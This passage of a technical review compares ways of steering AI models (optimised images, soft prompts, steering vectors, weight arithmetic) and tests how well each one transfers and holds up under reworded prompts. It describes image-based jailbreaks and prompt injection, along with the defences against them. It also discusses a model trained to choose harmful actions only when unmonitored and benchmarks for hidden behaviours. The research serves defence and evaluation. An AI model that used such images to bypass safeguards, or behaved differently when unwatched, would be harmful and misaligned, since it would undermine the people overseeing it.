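An image that worked on many models would let a customer steer a closed model without help from its provider. *VISOR++* tests whether its images work on seven models not used in the optimisation. It compares images optimised to reduce each behaviour with a random image. The sycophancy score fell by 7 points on GPT-4 Turbo, 3 on GPT-4V and 2 to 3 on two relatives of LLaVA. It stayed the same on Qwen2-VL and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rose by 2 on Llama 3.2 11B. For the closed models, the score is a percentage of answers to 50 questions, so 7 points is only three or four questions.

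No shift was larger than 8 points on any of the three behaviours, and the largest on Claude was 1.6. When the aim was to increase a behaviour, which includes strengthening refusal, the scores moved the right way only on the GPT-4 models. *VISOR++* calls the transfer weak but encouraging, though several of the shifts are small enough to be noise.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) had already found the same difficulty in a much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised images against more than 40 open models, singly and in groups of eight. The images worked on the models they were optimised against but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Transfer was strong only when the images were optimised against eight near-copies of the target model.

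These results also matter to a defender who updates a model. An image optimised on one version of the model raised the score for the induced behaviour from roughly 30% to about 87.5%. After two more passes over the same training data, with the architecture unchanged, the score with the image was about 40%, so most of the effect had disappeared. These images were jailbreaks, but a protective image could plausibly lose its effect in the same way, so the operator would have to retest it after every update and probably optimise it again.

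*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w reads off the answer. A second network can rotate the representation and adjust w so that it gives the same answer to every input. Any change to the input then affects both networks equally. But adding the same vector δ to each network's representation changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where Q reverses the rotation.

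Suppose δ has the strongest possible effect on the first network for its length. If the second network differs from the first by a random rotation in H dimensions, the ratio of δ's effect on the second network to its effect on the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 1.6%, and the effect on the second network is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

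An image behaves more like δ because the encoder and projection turn it into vectors specific to the model, even though this argument suggests that an input might transfer. In support of this, Gupta and colleagues found that projected vectors did transfer between models when optimised directly rather than through pixels. Soft prompts failed to transfer between independently developed language models but often worked at full strength across 13 versions of one Llama model, which differed only by up to 800 steps of fine-tuning. A soft prompt may therefore survive a light update better than an image, especially if the update also changes the projection, but no study has compared the two directly.

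Optimised images sometimes transfer to other models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a single image succeeded 32% of the time on average against closed commercial models, on a test set that excluded the most harmful requests. An attacker can keep trying, so this is a serious rate, but it is too low for a defender, who needs the image to work nearly every time.

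Steering images transfer poorly between models, so they are the best choice for few people. Optimising one requires gradients from the target model. The provider of a closed model has those gradients but can add the steering vector directly. Its customers lack the gradients and would have to use an image optimised on another model. The image is most useful to customers whose host serves an openly released model, because they can optimise it on their own copy and send it through the ordinary interface.

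Phute and Balakrishnan claim zero runtime overhead, but adding an image to a text-only request gives the model extra tokens to process. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, and IDEFICS2 turns one into 64.

### Protecting a model when the user also sends a picture

In the VISOR tests, the steering image was the only image. But many requests to a vision-language model already contain a picture, and that picture may be what makes the request dangerous. Two studies deal with this by combining the trained pixels with the user's image.

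In *Tit-for-Tat*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from a blank image and adjusted it until the model, when asked to describe it, replied with safety instructions such as putting safety first. They added this image's pixel values to the user's picture and placed written instructions before the user's text. They tested free-form answers on MM-SafetyBench, where most of the harmful content is in the picture, and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the attack success rate was 78.3% without a defence, 67.3% with the written instructions alone, 10.5% with the optimised image alone and 5.2% with both.

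The overlay alters the picture the model is supposed to look at. Hao and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability, but acknowledge that answers about tiny objects or fine detail may be less accurate.

*DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the picture slightly and surrounds it with a trained border 30 pixels wide, leaving its contents otherwise unchanged. On a 336-pixel image, the border takes up about a third of the area.

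The border's training objective is also better suited to safety than VISOR's, because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas VISOR's objective is to produce the same shift on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues compute a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes the two kinds of request. The training loss increases if a harmful request falls too low along this direction or a harmless one rises too high. A second loss term raises the probability of a suitable answer.

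They tested the border on FigStep, which they had not used in training. FigStep is a set of 500 harmful requests written as text inside pictures. They always combine the border with a written safety prompt, so the useful comparison is with that prompt alone. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model resisted.

| Model tested | Where the border was trained | No defence | Written prompt | Prompt and border |
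|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Same model | 43.0% | 44.2% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Same model | 73.6% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.6% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 58.0% | 67.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.8% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the border accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On the other models, the written prompt produces most of it, and the border adds between 0.6 and 3 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the border as generalising well across models, but these figures only weakly support that claim, because the prompt left almost nothing to improve on two of the three models.

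The training objective mattered more than the shape of the trained region. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, removing the activation term from the objective lowered resistance from 84.2% to 67.0%. Keeping that term but replacing the border with an overlay lowered it to 76.2%. As with VISOR, internal activations seem to be a useful training target for an image, though this comparison covers only one model.

The defence reduced the same model's general ability, lowering its score on MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning, from 1,818 to 1,602. But the model scored 1,538 with the written prompt alone, so the border doesn't seem to be the cause. In the same tests, it scored 1,403 with that prompt and the overlay method of Hao and colleagues, which suggests that changing the user's picture does reduce general ability.

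An operator can avoid much of the loss by adding the border only when necessary. Zhang and colleagues combined the border with a method that has the model check its own first answer for safety, and added the border only if that answer failed. Resistance on FigStep was 86.8%, and the MME score returned to about its undefended level. This makes good use of steering being removable, but the model has to generate some answers twice.

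Neither study includes a fine-tuned baseline. Both set safety training aside because of the data, labour or computation it needs. But both use VLGuard, a dataset built for safety fine-tuning, so a matched comparison would have been feasible. The results show that trained pixels can improve on a written prompt for some models, but not whether they come close to fine-tuned alignment.

There is not much evidence about altered images either. Websites and apps often resize or compress pictures, and neither VISOR study reports whether its images still work afterwards. In preliminary tests, Bailey, Ong and colleagues found that resistance to noise and compression varied with how they had constrained the image. Images with larger, recognisable features were the most resistant. Operators can avoid the problem by adding the trained pixels after all other processing, which customers who send them through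 somebody else's interface cannot do.

### The same channel is open to everyone else

If a defender can steer a model through an image, anyone else who can supply an image can do the same. *VISOR++* acknowledges that a sufficiently general steering image could suppress refusals or induce other unwanted behaviour. Soft prompts are safer in this respect. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* points out that an outsider can't use them for prompt injection, because ordinary interfaces accept text and pictures but not embeddings. A steering image enters through the same route as everyone else's pictures, and in the models tested here nothing marks the operator's image as having more authority than the user's.

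Fine-tuned alignment doesn't prevent an optimised image from changing a model's behaviour. Schaeffer and colleagues succeeded against every model whose gradients they could use, and the optimisation took about as long whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) describes images that make LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL disregard written safety instructions in most cases on one standard benchmark.

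Researchers have tested the protective images only against mild versions of these attacks. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the model but not access its internals. In one small test with 100 images made using the model's gradients, LLaVA resisted 93% with the trained border and 81% with a border of random pixels. A random border therefore provides much of the measured protection, perhaps because it disturbs the attacker's image. Hao and colleagues reduced the success rate of existing adversarial images on the same model from 62.0% to 1.4%, but they do not describe an attacker who optimised the image with the overlay in place.

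Attack figures can also overstate how much control an image gives. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) compared 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and altered pictures, with each colour value changed by at most 16 steps. The altered picture changed 66.4% of the answers, but only 0.76% contained any trace of the attacker's chosen content. The method passes the signal through a second network, which loses part of it, so a more direct attack could do better. Developers of protective images should also distinguish between disrupting a model's answers and controlling them, since a disruptive image may lower the attack success rate without making the model better at recognising harmful requests.

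*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) notes that defences against instructions hidden in images have received much less attention than defences against related risks. It proposes using gradients to find the image tokens responsible, then masking them. An operator using both this filter and a steering image would have to exempt the image, which the filter might otherwise treat as an attack.

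## Testing the behaviour under reworded prompts

Users ask for the same thing in many different ways, and no training set covers them all. Some methods prepare for this during training, such as *VISOR++*, which optimises each image on several prompts at once. To find out whether a behaviour holds, a developer has to test it on phrasings not used in training, and an average score isn't enough to judge the result.

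### Designing the test

The tester starts with a set of requests and writes several versions of each, all with the same meaning and the same correct response. The versions should differ in wording, format (a list instead of a paragraph, say), language and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The tester should run every method on the same versions, and the original model too, because its behaviour also varies with phrasing. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusal rates varied by 3 to 4 points between phrasings in pilot runs, so a gap of that size between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

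Suppose a steering vector is meant to make a model correct a user's false claim about a medicine. The table gives invented probabilities that the model corrects the claim.

| Version of the request | No steering | Steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 95% | +25 |
| Long, polite message | 65% | 90% | +25 |
| Claim placed after the question | 60% | 85% | +25 |
| Bulleted list | 55% | 80% | +25 |
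| Spanish | 70% | 40% | −30 |
| Mean | 64% | 78% | +14 |

The mean improves by 14 points, but the standard deviation of the changes is 22 points. A fifth of the versions get worse, and Spanish speakers would be better off without the vector. A useful report therefore gives the mean, the spread and the share of inputs with worse results, separately for each kind of rewording.

### Forty behaviours and four changes of prompt

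Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much steering varies between inputs, and they also tested steering under changed prompts. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as political and religious views, personality, sycophancy and willingness to accept new goals. They used 40% of the questions in each dataset to compute a difference-of-means vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat.

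Each question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. The measure starts from the scores, or logits, that the model turns into probabilities:

m = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

Tan and colleagues steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average m at each strength. The slope of the line is the steerability. With a slope of 1.5, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A negative slope means that increasing the strength makes the matching answer less likely.

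Even before the prompts changed, many individual questions had negative slopes, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. In several datasets, this happened on almost half the questions. Part of the effect came from the answer labels. In one dataset the model was easier to steer when the matching answer was B, and in another when it was A, although the training data had equal numbers of both. In other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

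They changed the prompt by adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For the belief that nobody is watching, the encouraging instruction told the model that humans were not watching it, and the discouraging one told it that they were. In two of the four tests, they computed the vector under the standard prompt and applied it after an encouraging or discouraging instruction in the user's message. In the other two, they computed it under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it to questions where the user's message did the opposite.

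The table gives rank correlations, on which 1 means that two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Quantities compared across datasets | Llama 2 7B | Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability on original and changed prompts | 0.891 | 0.694 |
| Variance of steerability on original and changed prompts | 0.535 | 0.341 |
| Gap in unsteered behaviour between two prompts, and how well the vector transfers | −0.26 | −0.46 |

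Behaviours that were easy to steer on the original prompts were mostly still easy to steer on the changed ones. Squaring the correlations in the first row shows that the original ranking accounts for about 79% of the variation in the new ranking on Llama, but only 48% on Qwen. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much strength a vector loses, because it would still be 1 if every behaviour lost half its steerability. Tan and colleagues report that average steerability was lower under the changed prompts, particularly on Qwen.

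The last row shows a weak tendency for vectors to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This is unwelcome because developers usually want steering for situations where a model would otherwise not behave as they intend.

Steerability depended mostly on the dataset. The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in the two models, even though the models differ in size and training. The correlation was 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on the changed ones. Switching models is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour steers badly.

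Tan and colleagues conclude that steering vectors generalise "reasonably well but not perfectly". But Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, later cites the same study for the claim that generalisation to new prompts or minor rephrasing is "often poor". The correlations fit Tan and colleagues' description better, at least for Llama and for behaviours that steer well to begin with. "Often poor" is more accurate for Qwen and for the several concepts that Tan and colleagues call brittle.

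The study doesn't show how minor rephrasing affects the behaviour, because the questions were never reworded. An added instruction to behave in the opposite way is probably a harsher change than a paraphrase, but it is a different kind. All the tests were also multiple choice, so they don't show how longer answers would vary.

### Predicting failure from the activations

A developer would like to know before deployment which behaviours a steering vector will control poorly. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for warning signs in the activations used to compute the vector. Braun's thesis extends the analysis. Both studies use Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets from the same collection.

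One of these signs is that the training questions produce activation differences that point in different directions. Each question gives a difference Δ between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. The average cosine between each Δ and v measures how closely the directions match. If the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), v is (0.5, 0.5) and both cosines are 0.71. If they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they cancel and v is zero.

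Braun found that the differences were on average about twice as long as v for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable. When the differences have similar lengths, their average cosine with v is roughly the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

Another sign is overlap between the two sets of activations. After projecting them onto the line through their averages, Braun computes:

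d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the projected activations for matching and non-matching answers, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 4 leaves about 2% of each set on the wrong side of the midpoint between the averages, and a d′ of 1 leaves about 31%.

Across the 36 datasets, both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of inputs pushed the wrong way. They take little extra computation because the developer already has the activations. However, they only rank behaviours and don't give a cut-off below which steering should be abandoned. Because the test questions had the same format as the training questions, a good score also may not predict whether steering will work on reworded prompts.

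Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer, and none was clearly better. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Depending on the format, steering pushed 29% to 43% of inputs the wrong way. For individual datasets, the figure ranged from 3% to 50%. Such a push doesn't always change the answer, because the model may already have favoured the right one strongly enough.

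Braun's experiment varied the format of the training data but not its content, so it does not support his conclusion that better data cannot fix the unreliability. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, computed vectors for ten concepts from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. These vectors averaged 0.306 on AxBench, compared with 0.565 for vectors computed from balanced topics. When they kept only the directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, the score on the skewed data rose to 0.543. At least some failures therefore come from incidental features of the training examples, which a developer can balance or filter out.

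*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports stronger predictions for a narrower problem. The method applies the model's final output matrix to activations at an earlier layer and measures how often the correct next word already has the highest score. On five models, this accuracy at the best layer predicted how well steering would work for 24 simple concepts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering worked well for continents but hardly at all for whether a number is odd or even.

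All these concepts have one-word answers, and Billa built the prompts from a common template. When the prompts and answers varied more in form, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Honesty and appropriate refusal can't be reduced to one-word answers, so the method can't yet screen the behaviours that matter most for alignment.

Khan and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a feature must be steered to raise the refusal rate by ten points. Features whose directions lie close to many others tended to need less steering. The correlation was −0.546 in the best case and about half that on a Llama model. This could shorten the search for a suitable strength, but it doesn't predict which inputs steering will fail on.

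The type of behaviour is a rougher guide to how reliably steering works. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that steering worked most reliably for traits that affect an answer's overall structure and style, and least reliably for unconventional styles and styles that appear only in parts of an answer.

### Paraphrase tests

Two studies from 2026 did change the wording. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, researchers took activations from programming prompts and used them to steer the model on another prompt. The steering still largely worked when the second prompt used a held-out phrasing, though less often than with identical phrasing. The researchers suggest that averaging the activations over several phrasings removes what is specific to each.

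*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested steering that suppresses a model's knowledge of particular texts. A gate first detects whether a query concerns those texts. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, original and paraphrased queries gave identical results. The gate probably explains much of this, because it compares sentence embeddings, which are trained to place paraphrases close together. In this test, the wording of the texts used to compute the vectors mattered more than the wording of the queries. When the researchers used a paraphrased version of the texts, steering still worked but was weaker on both sets of queries.

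Fine-tuned models are sensitive to wording too. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) measured how much a model's responses change when prompts are misspelled, reworded or reformatted. Conventional instruction tuning, which trains only on the response tokens, gave the least sensitive model in just one of 15 combinations of model and training data. The tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models, and for Llama 3 8B this held for each training dataset. Giving the response tokens a moderate weight in the loss balanced robustness and performance better.

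Training a model to handle paraphrases helps a little. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) repeatedly find a small change to the model's internal representation that acts like a difficult paraphrase, then train the weights to handle it. This raised the win rate on the worst phrasing of each request by 0.5 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Fine-tuned behaviour can also be nearly immune to rewording. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) trained models to follow instructions about which features of a text to use or ignore when classifying it. Replacing the training instructions with ten paraphrases of each type barely changed accuracy. This was a narrow classification task, so the result may not hold for a typical chat model.

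There seems to be no direct test of soft prompts on paraphrased requests. Ostermann and colleagues rate soft prompts positively for generalisation, but the evidence they cite, from Lester and colleagues, concerns transfer between domains. Rewording a request can change a soft prompt's effect because it changes how much attention the soft prompt gets. The training data probably matter a great deal. The soft tokens used to defend against prompt injection were trained on tens of thousands of different instructions, so they have less room to overfit to one phrasing than a soft prompt trained on a single task.

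No published study appears to test soft prompts, steering vectors, optimised images and fine-tuned models on the same reworded prompts. Existing studies also use different measures, such as changes in logits, win rates and classification accuracy, so their results can't be combined into a ranking. The results do show that rewording can affect fine-tuned alignment, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed standard.

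### Long inputs and long conversations

Adding text around a request can also dilute a prefix, even if the request keeps its meaning, and steering vectors have a similar problem. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) tested vectors that make a model put its answer in quotation marks while it searches a long text for a fact. Ordinary vectors worked on inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens one method's success rate fell by more than half. A version designed to leave the model's attention pattern intact held up better, which suggests that disturbed attention is part of the cause.

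Small side effects on long inputs may therefore mean that the steering had little effect of any kind. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how steering changed accuracy on 180 questions about texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and the largest change was 6.1 points. The researchers suggest that their steering directions may not apply as well to such inputs, which could explain why accuracy changed so little.

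Long answers seem to be less of a problem when steering continues throughout. *VERS* (2026) added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer to reduce a reasoning model's expressions of doubt. This removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph, while a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. However, the edits remain in the stored keys and values, and *VERS* cites other work in which editing at every token made the output incoherent after a few conversation turns.

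Xenos and colleagues followed steered conversations for 20 turns, using a score that combines expression of the target concept with fluency. Their filtered vector kept a score of 80% and eventually matched a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted. The effect of a well-made vector can thus last about as long as that of a written instruction, although the comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned model.

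*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has a steered model talk to an unsteered copy of itself for five or ten turns and counts repeated sentences and phrases. Repetition tends to rise as a conversation gets longer even without steering, because there is more earlier text to repeat, so tests of this kind need an unsteered conversation for comparison.

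The training data may also affect how long a behaviour lasts. *DIAL* (2026) used single requests paired with instructions to train a small network, which takes the instruction as input and computes a different shift for each token. A behaviour learned from single requests might fade as a conversation goes on, whether the trained values are in the weights or outside them. If so, adding earlier turns to the training data could help. There seems to be no comparable turn-by-turn test of soft prompts or steering images.

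## Testing the behaviour on new tasks

Developers need a behaviour to hold both when a request is reworded and when the model does kinds of tasks missing from the training data. On these new tasks, the first results favoured frozen models.

### The early case for freezing the weights

Lester and colleagues trained a soft prompt and a fully fine-tuned model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested both on six other question-answering datasets without further training. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

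| Test set | Subject | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The soft prompt scored higher on four of the six new sets and averaged 2.0 points higher over all six. The whole advantage came from TextbookQA, and on the other five sets the soft prompt averaged 0.1 points lower. In a second test, both methods were trained to recognise duplicate questions on a website, then tested on recognising paraphrases in news. The soft prompt was 3.2 points more accurate, but only 0.5 points more accurate when the two tasks were swapped.

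Li and Liang found a larger gap when they asked models to describe data from categories absent from training. They scored the text with BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a reference description. On GPT-2 Medium, the prefix scored 45.6 and full fine-tuning 27.7. On GPT-2 Large, which has about twice as many parameters, the prefix scored 47.7 and full fine-tuning 43.1. The gap shrank from 17.9 points to 4.6, so it may disappear in a model ten times larger.

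Lester and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning lets a model memorise particular words and accidental patterns in the training set, which mislead it elsewhere, while a frozen model keeps its general understanding of language. Li and Liang's results partly support this. Adapters, small trained layers inserted between frozen ones, handled the new categories about as well as prefixes did. But training only the top two layers of GPT-2 Medium, which also leaves most of the model frozen, scored 18.9, worse than full fine-tuning. Li and Liang call the reason for the advantage an open question.

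Even a large gain in accuracy would be weak evidence about alignment. The frozen model already has most of the ability it needs to answer a new set of questions, so the soft prompt mainly has to avoid damaging that ability. But alignment often requires the model to depart from its usual behaviour. Suppose a model flatters users by default, and a soft prompt has taught it to correct false claims about medicine. If the prompt leaves the model's general behaviour intact on legal questions, the model will still flatter users there. Preserving general behaviour, which protects accuracy, could therefore stop a safety behaviour from carrying over to new tasks.

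Few later tests have used modern language models. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), a survey, warns that prompt tuning may fall behind full fine-tuning when the distribution gap is large, the reverse of what Lester and colleagues saw. The closest safety result is that the soft tokens that defend against prompt injection carried over well to tool use on three of four models. Evidence on fine-tuned alignment is also incomplete. According to *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), earlier work on how preference training transfers typically covered a single training objective.

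### Weights and activations trained on the same narrow data

Fierro and Roger (2025) make the most direct comparison of steering vectors with weight changes on new tasks, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They assume that a developer can judge a model's behaviour only in simple situations but needs that behaviour to hold in harder ones.

They begin with simple questions and use a system prompt to make the model answer them with a trait, such as sycophancy. A second system prompt produces answers with the opposite trait. They remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA. If θ₀ is the original model's weights and θ₊ and θ₋ are those of the two copies, the direction for the trait is:

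w = θ₊ − θ₋

The steered model has the weights θ₀ + k·w, where k sets the strength and a negative k pushes against the trait. Subtracting the second copy's weight changes from the first's to get w removes what both copies learned. For example, if training changes two weights by (1, 3) in the first copy and (−1, 3) in the second, w is (2, 0). The shared change of 3, which might reflect the topic or length of the answers, cancels out. This is the same idea as subtracting average activations, but it changes the weights, so it counts as weight-level alignment.

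Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with ordinary fine-tuning and with persona vectors, which are steering vectors computed from average activations. For sycophancy, their test sets were further from the training data than those in earlier steering studies. The persona vectors were surprisingly weak on these tests. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone, which matters because a model can sound blunt and still agree with a false claim.

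Another test used a model trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user suggests an answer. The suggestions were always right in training, which rewarded the model for deferring to the user, but always wrong in the test. Weight steering again corrected this deference better than activation steering did.

The test for the "evil" trait was a set of multiple-choice questions about whether to do something unethical. Activation steering generalised less well than weight steering when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, and activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

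The refusal test is closest to a real safety problem. Fierro and Roger trained a model never to refuse school mathematics questions. Their only refusal data concerned blatantly harmful requests, and they tested the model on harmful requests phrased like school mathematics. A steering vector computed from the refusal data did not work, as one might expect, since it applies the same change to similar-looking requests that need different treatment. Weight steering worked, and so did mixing the refusal examples into the mathematics training, which generalised surprisingly far. A developer who can retrain the model may therefore not need weight steering for this purpose.

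Fierro and Roger conclude that weight steering often generalises further than activation steering, giving more control on new inputs before general ability declines. However, they tested only one activation method. Vectors trained by gradient descent, which did much better on AxBench than averaged ones, might narrow the gap. Weight steering may also have room to improve, since they made little effort to optimise it. They checked for side effects with only a few multiple-choice tests.

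### An honesty vector that carried over

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues judged steering much more favourably in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They computed a single honesty vector from 50 scenarios and used it without refitting in several unrelated settings.

In each scenario, the model plays an assistant that made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The two system prompts differ only in their last instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and trained a classifier to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. The classifier gives a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. A token's position along v is ρ, and the token counts as dishonest if ρ is below m.

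They steered in three ways. The first adds a fixed vector to every token. The other two change only tokens with ρ below m. One moves such a token to a set target in the honest range. The other mirrors it across the boundary, replacing h with:

h + 2α(m − ρ)v

If m is 0 and α is 1, a token at −2 moves to 2, a token at −0.1 moves to 0.1, and a token at 1 does not move. Both methods are more flexible than a fixed vector because the size of the change depends on the token.

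The table shows how the vector did on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by lying to the crewmates. Only the two impostors were steered towards honesty. The last row shows how much steering reduced the model's general knowledge.

| Measure | No steering | Fixed vector | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
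| MASK honesty, Llama 3.3 70B | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MASK honesty, Qwen3.6 27B | 63.2% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Games won by crewmates, Llama 3.3 70B | 49% | – | 95% | 80% |
| MMLU accuracy, Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |

Herbster and colleagues attribute the crewmates' victories to honesty because they say neither method measurably reduced ability, which is doubtful for the target method. It lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the crewmates' 95% win rate may reflect impostors who played badly. The mirror method lowered the score by about three points, so its 80% win rate is the better estimate of honesty's effect.

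The third setting was AuditBench, in which an investigating agent has to uncover hidden behaviours that models have been trained to have but don't disclose when asked. The agent succeeded in about 83% to 91% of cases with the honesty vector as a tool, compared with 42% to 44% without any steering. The benchmark's original steering tool had done worse than no steering, at 35% to 39%. Herbster and colleagues changed both the data behind the vector and the way of applying it, so it is unclear which change caused the improvement.

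*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also reports gains on MASK, in six of seven models, by spreading the steering over many layers. Its settings were chosen on a quarter of MASK, and the reported average covers all of MASK, including that quarter, so it is a weaker test of transfer. Neither honesty study fine-tuned a model for honesty on the same data, so they show that steering can carry over to new tasks, but not that it does so as well as fine-tuning.

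### Vectors that hardly worked outside their own dataset

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found almost no transfer in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty, power-seeking and extraversion. For each question, they made two versions, each ending in a different answer letter, and subtracted the activations at that letter in one version from those in the other. On held-out questions from the same dataset, the vectors worked up to a strength of about 2 on Llama 3 8B and 6 on Llama 3 70B.

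They then wrote 540 new questions like those users might ask, 60 for each of nine behaviours. Half offered a choice between two options, and the other half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. A judge model scored each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and they multiplied the two scores. Steering in the intended direction made no obvious difference at any strength. The behaviour score trended slightly upward between strengths of −2 and 2, but the combined score did not peak at any positive strength.

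Transfer also failed in the other direction. Vectors made from one pair of short descriptions of a behaviour did poorly on the multiple-choice questions, although they began to steer in the intended direction on the larger model. Hao, Panda and colleagues conclude that a vector can be expected to work only on the kind of input it was made from.

Vectors made from fewer examples also did more damage. At strength 2, a vector from one pair lowered the 70B model's MMLU score by 60% relative to the unsteered score, while a vector from 55 pairs lowered it by 7.4%. Averaging over more pairs removes features unrelated to the behaviour.

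A single example can be enough if the vector is optimised instead of averaged. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when a scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. They used gradient descent on one monitored scenario, where the model behaves well, to find a vector that made it choose the harmful action.

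Adding their best vector in new scenarios flipped 93.4% of the model's harmless choices to harmful ones. Subtracting it flipped 83.4% of its harmful choices to harmless ones, although the training included no scenario in which the model misbehaved by itself. This would help a developer who suspects hidden misbehaviour but has no examples of it. In earlier experiments by the test's creators, a vector computed from averages on the same kind of data made the model choose harmful actions whether it was added or subtracted.

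However, the test only involved choices between two letters, and the new scenarios came from the same collection as the training example. The figures are for the best of several vectors, and results varied widely with the training example. Dunefsky and Cohan saw the same wide variation in vectors that affect refusal. A developer would therefore have to train several vectors and use validation data to choose between them.

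### Why the verdicts differ

The source of the vector probably explains much of the difference in results. Hao, Panda and colleagues took activations at the letter of an answer, where the model is selecting an option, so their vector may have little to do with how the model writes a paragraph. Herbster and colleagues used whole answers in the model's own words, from prompts that differed only in whether they asked for the truth. But this can't explain everything, since Fierro and Roger also used whole answers produced under contrasting prompts.

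On MASK, the fixed vector did about as well as the two selective methods, and slightly better on Qwen, so their more elaborate steering rules are not the main reason either. Those rules mattered mostly for side effects.

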